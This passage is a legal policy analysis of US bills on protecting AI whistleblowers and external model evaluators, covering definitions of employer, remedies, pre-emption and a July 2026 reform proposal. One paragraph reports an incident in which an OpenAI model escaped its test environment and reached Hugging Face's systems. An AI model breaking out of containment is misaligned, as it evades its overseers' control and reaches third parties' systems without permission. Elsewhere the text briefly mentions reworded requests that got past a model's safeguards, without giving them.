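For voluntary tests, legislators could instead give evaluators permission to report, with the same protection from contract claims that European auditors have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports about risks, as the cybersecurity field does. With permission, METR could keep a minor incident confidential and still report a serious one. But Ana's nonprofit could also stay silent, and the developer could reward it with access to the next model.

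## Bills in Congress and the proposal to cover evaluators

Congress was considering several protections for AI whistleblowers in early December 2026, but none had become law. The strongest bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would stop Ana's nonprofit from dismissing her for reporting a dangerous model, even if nobody had broken the law. It would not stop the developer from suing her or withdrawing its models. In July 2026, researchers from two advocacy and research groups proposed changes that would also give evaluators and their organisations a claim against the developer.

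The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and a member of the new Congress would have to introduce it again.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senator Grassley introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

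- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The person needs only a reasonable belief and may report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

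Unlike California's SB 53, the bill doesn't require the danger to threaten 50 people, so it could protect a tester who reported that a model can help a gang shut down a hospital network.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would require a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. They also argue that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They wrote the analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

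They slightly overstate the burden, because the bill also protects people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a company failed to respond. But an external evaluator often has little basis for a belief about the response. Ana's access ended before release, and she doesn't know what the developer did with her results. She could repeat her test on the public model, and if the same reworded requests still worked, she could reasonably believe that the developer had failed to respond. An evaluator who tested a model used only inside the company couldn't check.

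### Why the bill binds the nonprofit but not the developer

The bill forbids retaliation only by an "employer", which it defines as someone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. The nonprofit pays Ana's salary, so it is her employer. Unlike New York's general whistleblower law, the bill doesn't require the danger to come from the employer's own conduct. The nonprofit therefore couldn't lawfully fire her for telling a federal agency about the developer's model, even if the developer had threatened to end the nonprofit's access.

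The developer pays Ana nothing, so she has no claim against it. Free use of its models wouldn't change that. Even if a court treated free tokens as compensation, the developer gives them to the nonprofit, not to an individual. H.R. 3460 contains the same definition, according to the copy on Congress.wiki.

The definition of a "covered individual" already includes employees, whoever employs them. If Congress added evaluators to it by name, Ana would still have no claim against the developer unless Congress also changed the definition of an employer. Gitau and colleagues, however, attribute this gap mainly to the definition of a "covered individual".

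If Ana were self-employed and the developer paid her, she would have a claim. The developer couldn't lawfully cancel her contract because of her report. She would be covered without having to pass California's ABC test, even if she hired an assistant. The bill also protects former contractors and prohibits blacklisting, so she could argue that the developer may not refuse her future work either. Free use of a model as payment would probably count as "any compensation". A specialist who declined all payment would have no employer under the bill, and so no protection.

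No contract may waive the rights in the bill. This helps a self-employed tester, who could argue that a lawsuit over a protected report is itself retaliation. It doesn't help Ana much, because she is the nonprofit's employee and the bill gives her rights only against her employer. The developer could still sue her for misusing its secrets, or sue the nonprofit for breach of contract.

The requirement that the report be a "lawful act" is also a problem. The federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of a suspected violation of law, but not reports of a danger alone. In the lawful-danger version, the nonprofit might argue that Ana unlawfully disclosed a trade secret and so lost the bill's protection. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

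Ana is protected if she warns her own managers, but not if she warns the developer's safety team, because nobody on that team works for her employer.

If the nonprofit dismissed her, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. The bill allows several years to bring the court case, but the department would follow a procedure from an aviation law that sets a 90-day deadline for complaints. Someone who relied on the longer period could miss that deadline and lose her claim before reaching court.

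### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors. They point out that the current bills protect only people a company pays, so Ana would gain no protection against the developer.

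The defence bill had not become law when the House prepared its text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether that text includes the whistleblower amendment, so evaluators shouldn't rely on the amendment.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader draft in June. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same definition of an employer, so it has the same gap. It defines an "AI violation" more narrowly, as a breach of federal law related to AI, and drops the separate protection for reports of security lapses.

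The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the section as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law. But the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers disclosures about violations of any law and about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

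If a court applied that wording to private workers, section 113 would protect Ana in the lawful-danger version, and she wouldn't have to show that she doubted the developer's response. The nonprofit could object that the paragraphs concern disclosures by federal employees. Ana could reply that the reference would then add almost nothing to a section about private employers. Her argument would be reasonable, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by writing the danger test into section 113.

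The draft would also make some false statements about safety a breach of federal law. A frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which it used third parties. It could not knowingly give a false impression of catastrophic risk in that report. If Ana's developer denied her findings there, her disclosure to a federal agency would clearly concern an AI violation. The ban wouldn't cover a denial made only in a press release.

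Licensed auditors would have a much better channel to the government than the auditors Illinois will require. They would send their reports directly to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would have to give it the unredacted version on request. If new information led them to determine that a developer's earlier account of an audit was inaccurate or materially misleading, they would have to tell the centre within seven days. They would have the same deadline to alert the Attorney General after determining that a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

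None of this would apply to Ana's nonprofit unless it got a licence and the developer hired it as an auditor. The draft gives licensed auditors "immunity from suit" only for claims over losses that a catastrophe causes. It doesn't mention claims for breach of confidence, and the audit section doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next time because the last one was too frank.

### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

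Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. According to BillTrack50, it would require annual independent audits of large developers and continuing assessments of very large ones by licensed organisations. It is unclear whether the sponsors kept section 113 of the Great American AI Act. If they didn't, the bill would create more work for outside evaluators without protecting those who report what they find.

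Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing models during tests. His concern followed an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees.

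The proposal to cover evaluators competes with many other AI bills. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Would federal law displace state protection?

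The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause overriding state law, so Ana could probably use it alongside California's protections. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would exempt generally applicable laws, court-made remedies, and laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

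California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to every industry, so they should survive a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The whistleblower sections of SB 53 are less secure because they apply only to frontier developers. A developer could argue that these sections regulate AI development, while an employee could answer that they regulate how companies treat workers. Illinois's new subsection on violations of its AI Act might survive, but it would protect fewer reports if federal law overrode many of the duties in that Act.

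If part of SB 53 were lost, Ana could report violations of fewer state rules under section 1102.5. But that section also covers violations of federal law, so the draft's new federal duties could replace some of the lost state rules.

Those duties would expire after three years, along with the ban on state laws, unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date, so it could outlast many of the rules it was meant to help enforce.

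Congress left a proposal to override state AI laws out of the previous year's defence bill despite President Trump's support, after strong opposition from both parties, according to MeriTalk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the new draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An evaluator in California or Illinois would need to read the final pre-emption clause as closely as any new whistleblower clause.

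### The July 2026 proposal

Gitau and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but want Congress to change several parts of it. They would replace "covered individual" with "covered person" and include anyone to whom an employer has granted access to "a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information" under a written agreement. "Person" would include organisations.

This definition would cover Ana's nonprofit, which signed such an agreement, whether or not it took payment. It should also cover Ana, since she tested the model under the same agreement, but the developer might argue that it granted access only to the nonprofit. Congress could prevent that argument by adding "and anyone who works for such a person". Someone who tested only a public model would not be covered, although Sayidali and colleagues complain elsewhere that such researchers risk suspension or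 a lawsuit.

The proposal would also widen the definition of "employer" to include any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer through a written contract, paid or not. The developer decides which models Ana can test and for how long, so it would count as her employer. If it demanded her dismissal, she could bring a claim against both the developer and the nonprofit. The proposal cites *Lawson* and the statute on federal contractors as precedents, though neither clearly gives an outsider a claim against the company that controls access.

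But even if the nonprofit had the right to sue, the bill might not prohibit a company from cutting off the nonprofit's access to its models. The bill prohibits discrimination in someone's "terms and conditions of employment" or, for contractors, their terms of work. The nonprofit isn't anyone's employee, and a court might not treat an unpaid organisation's access to models as a term of work. The proposal doesn't change this wording, so Congress would need to add something like "or withdraw, restrict or refuse access to an AI system".

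Another change would ban agreements that could "reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. The ban follows the SEC's Rule 21F-17, but would cover reports about AI dangers as well as investor fraud. OpenAI's published requirement that it approve any "publication or disclosure" would probably violate the ban unless the full contract contained an exception. Ana would benefit before she reported anything, because the developer would have to rewrite her agreement. The proposal would let the Department of Labor fine people who break the bill's rule against retaliation. Congress should expressly extend those fines to unlawful agreements so that the department can enforce the ban too.

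The proposal would also protect people who go public if official or internal channels have failed, if there is an imminent and serious danger, or if they reasonably believe that using those channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. Most private employees in the United States have no such protection when they go directly to the public. Federal employees already do, as the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean showed, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the country.

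Under the proposal, an evaluator could tell a newspaper if a federal agency ignored her for a reasonable time. She might not have to wait, because hardly any American authority has clear power over a dangerous but lawful model, and nearly every evaluator could reasonably fear retaliation. Going to the press could therefore become a common first step instead of a last resort. The proposal excludes classified information from protection, but not hazardous details. A safer version would require her to try an authority first unless the danger was imminent, and would never protect publishing the wording of prompts that got past a model's safeguards.

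The table compares the three texts, assuming that Ana reports to a federal agency except in the last row.

| What happens | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | AIWI and CARMA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit dismisses Ana for reporting a statement that breaks only Californian law | Protected if she also reports the developer's failure to deal with the danger | Possibly protected, through the reference to federal employees' rights | Protected, because breaches of state AI law count |
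| The nonprofit dismisses her for reporting a lawful danger | Protected if she reasonably believes the developer hasn't responded appropriately | Possibly protected, through the same reference | Protected, with no test of the developer's response |
| The developer pressures the nonprofit into dismissing her | Claim against the nonprofit only | Claim against the nonprofit only, if the report qualifies | Claim against both |
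| The developer withdraws the nonprofit's access | No claim | No claim | Uncertain, because of the wording on terms of work |
| The developer cancels a self-employed Ana's paid contract | Claim against the developer | Claim against the developer, if the report qualifies | Claim against the developer |
| She tells a newspaper | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected under the conditions for going public |

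### Objections to covering evaluators

If a law made it risky to stop working with an evaluator, developers might be less willing to start, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to test its models itself. Several of the proposed penalties would add to this deterrent. A company could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. An executive who wilfully retaliated against someone for reporting a substantial danger could face up to five years in prison.

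The proposal permits reports but doesn't require them, so it would probably discourage developers less than a duty to report would. Sayidali and colleagues note that Anthropic has also encouraged companies to support independent red-teaming. But a developer might still share less about its internal incidents. Congress could reduce that risk by leaving out the criminal penalties for decisions about access.

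The EU may soon provide some evidence, because its whistleblower directive already covers evaluators and their organisations. If developers start avoiding evaluators in the EU but not those in California, that would support the objection.

Hazardous details could also leak, even if the law protects only reports to officials. Unlike SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't exempt reports from public records requests. Congress could add that exemption, require agencies to provide a secure channel, and protect only disclosures reasonably needed to show the danger.

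Wider coverage could also invite opportunistic claims. An evaluation organisation that a developer is about to drop for poor testing could send an agency an alarming report, then claim that losing access was retaliation. The July proposal would presume retaliation if an employer acted within 90 days of a report, so the developer would have to prove its real reason. The wide definition of a covered person might also let a corporate customer with early access to a model use the law in a commercial dispute.

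Requiring reasonable belief would defeat some of these claims, and a developer with written complaints about the organisation's work could rebut the presumption. Congress could also limit the new category to people and organisations that test models for safety, which would exclude most customers. The presumption would still help honest evaluators, because evidence of a developer's motives is usually inside the company. But 90 days is short, because a developer can wait until its next model to withdraw access.

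Public industry objections to covering evaluators in the federal bills are hard to find. The clearest record is the opposition to SB 53 in California, where business groups disliked that the bill protected reports of danger as well as illegality. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does the same, but that objection applies equally to covering a developer's own staff.

### Could anyone restore the access?

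A law that clearly banned withdrawing an evaluator's access would still need an effective remedy. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, are for people who lose jobs. They would not help an unpaid nonprofit evaluator. The bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy", which a court could use to order renewed access if Congress made the nonprofit a covered person.

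A judge might fairly readily order a developer to restore access if it ended a test halfway through an agreement that promised, say, 20 days, because the contract would already define the model, the period and the security rules. A judge would be more reluctant to order access to the next model, which nobody had promised, and couldn't easily supervise the developer's cooperation. The developer could obey the order while giving the nonprofit slow, black-box access and answering none of its questions.

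The Department of Labor could take 180 days to handle a complaint, while a pre-release test may last less than a week. The July proposal would let covered persons outside ordinary employment go straight to federal court if the department's procedure didn't suit them. It would also let officials ask a court for a temporary order once they found reasonable cause. The nonprofit should also be able to request that order, because an official might not act before the model's release.

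Damages could deter retaliation even where they couldn't restore a working relationship. Congress could set a fixed sum for each model that a developer wrongly withholds from an evaluator, so that an unpaid nonprofit wouldn't have to prove lost income. This would compensate the nonprofit, but the public still wouldn't know whether the next model was safe.

For the public, having some independent evaluator matters more than restoring access to Ana's nonprofit. The Great American AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation order extra audits of large developers, including to reproduce or validate earlier audit findings. If the centre had a similar power over voluntary evaluations, it could respond to suspicious withdrawals of access by sending in another organisation at the developer's expense. The developer would gain little by excluding the nonprofit, since it would still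 have to admit a tester it hadn't chosen.
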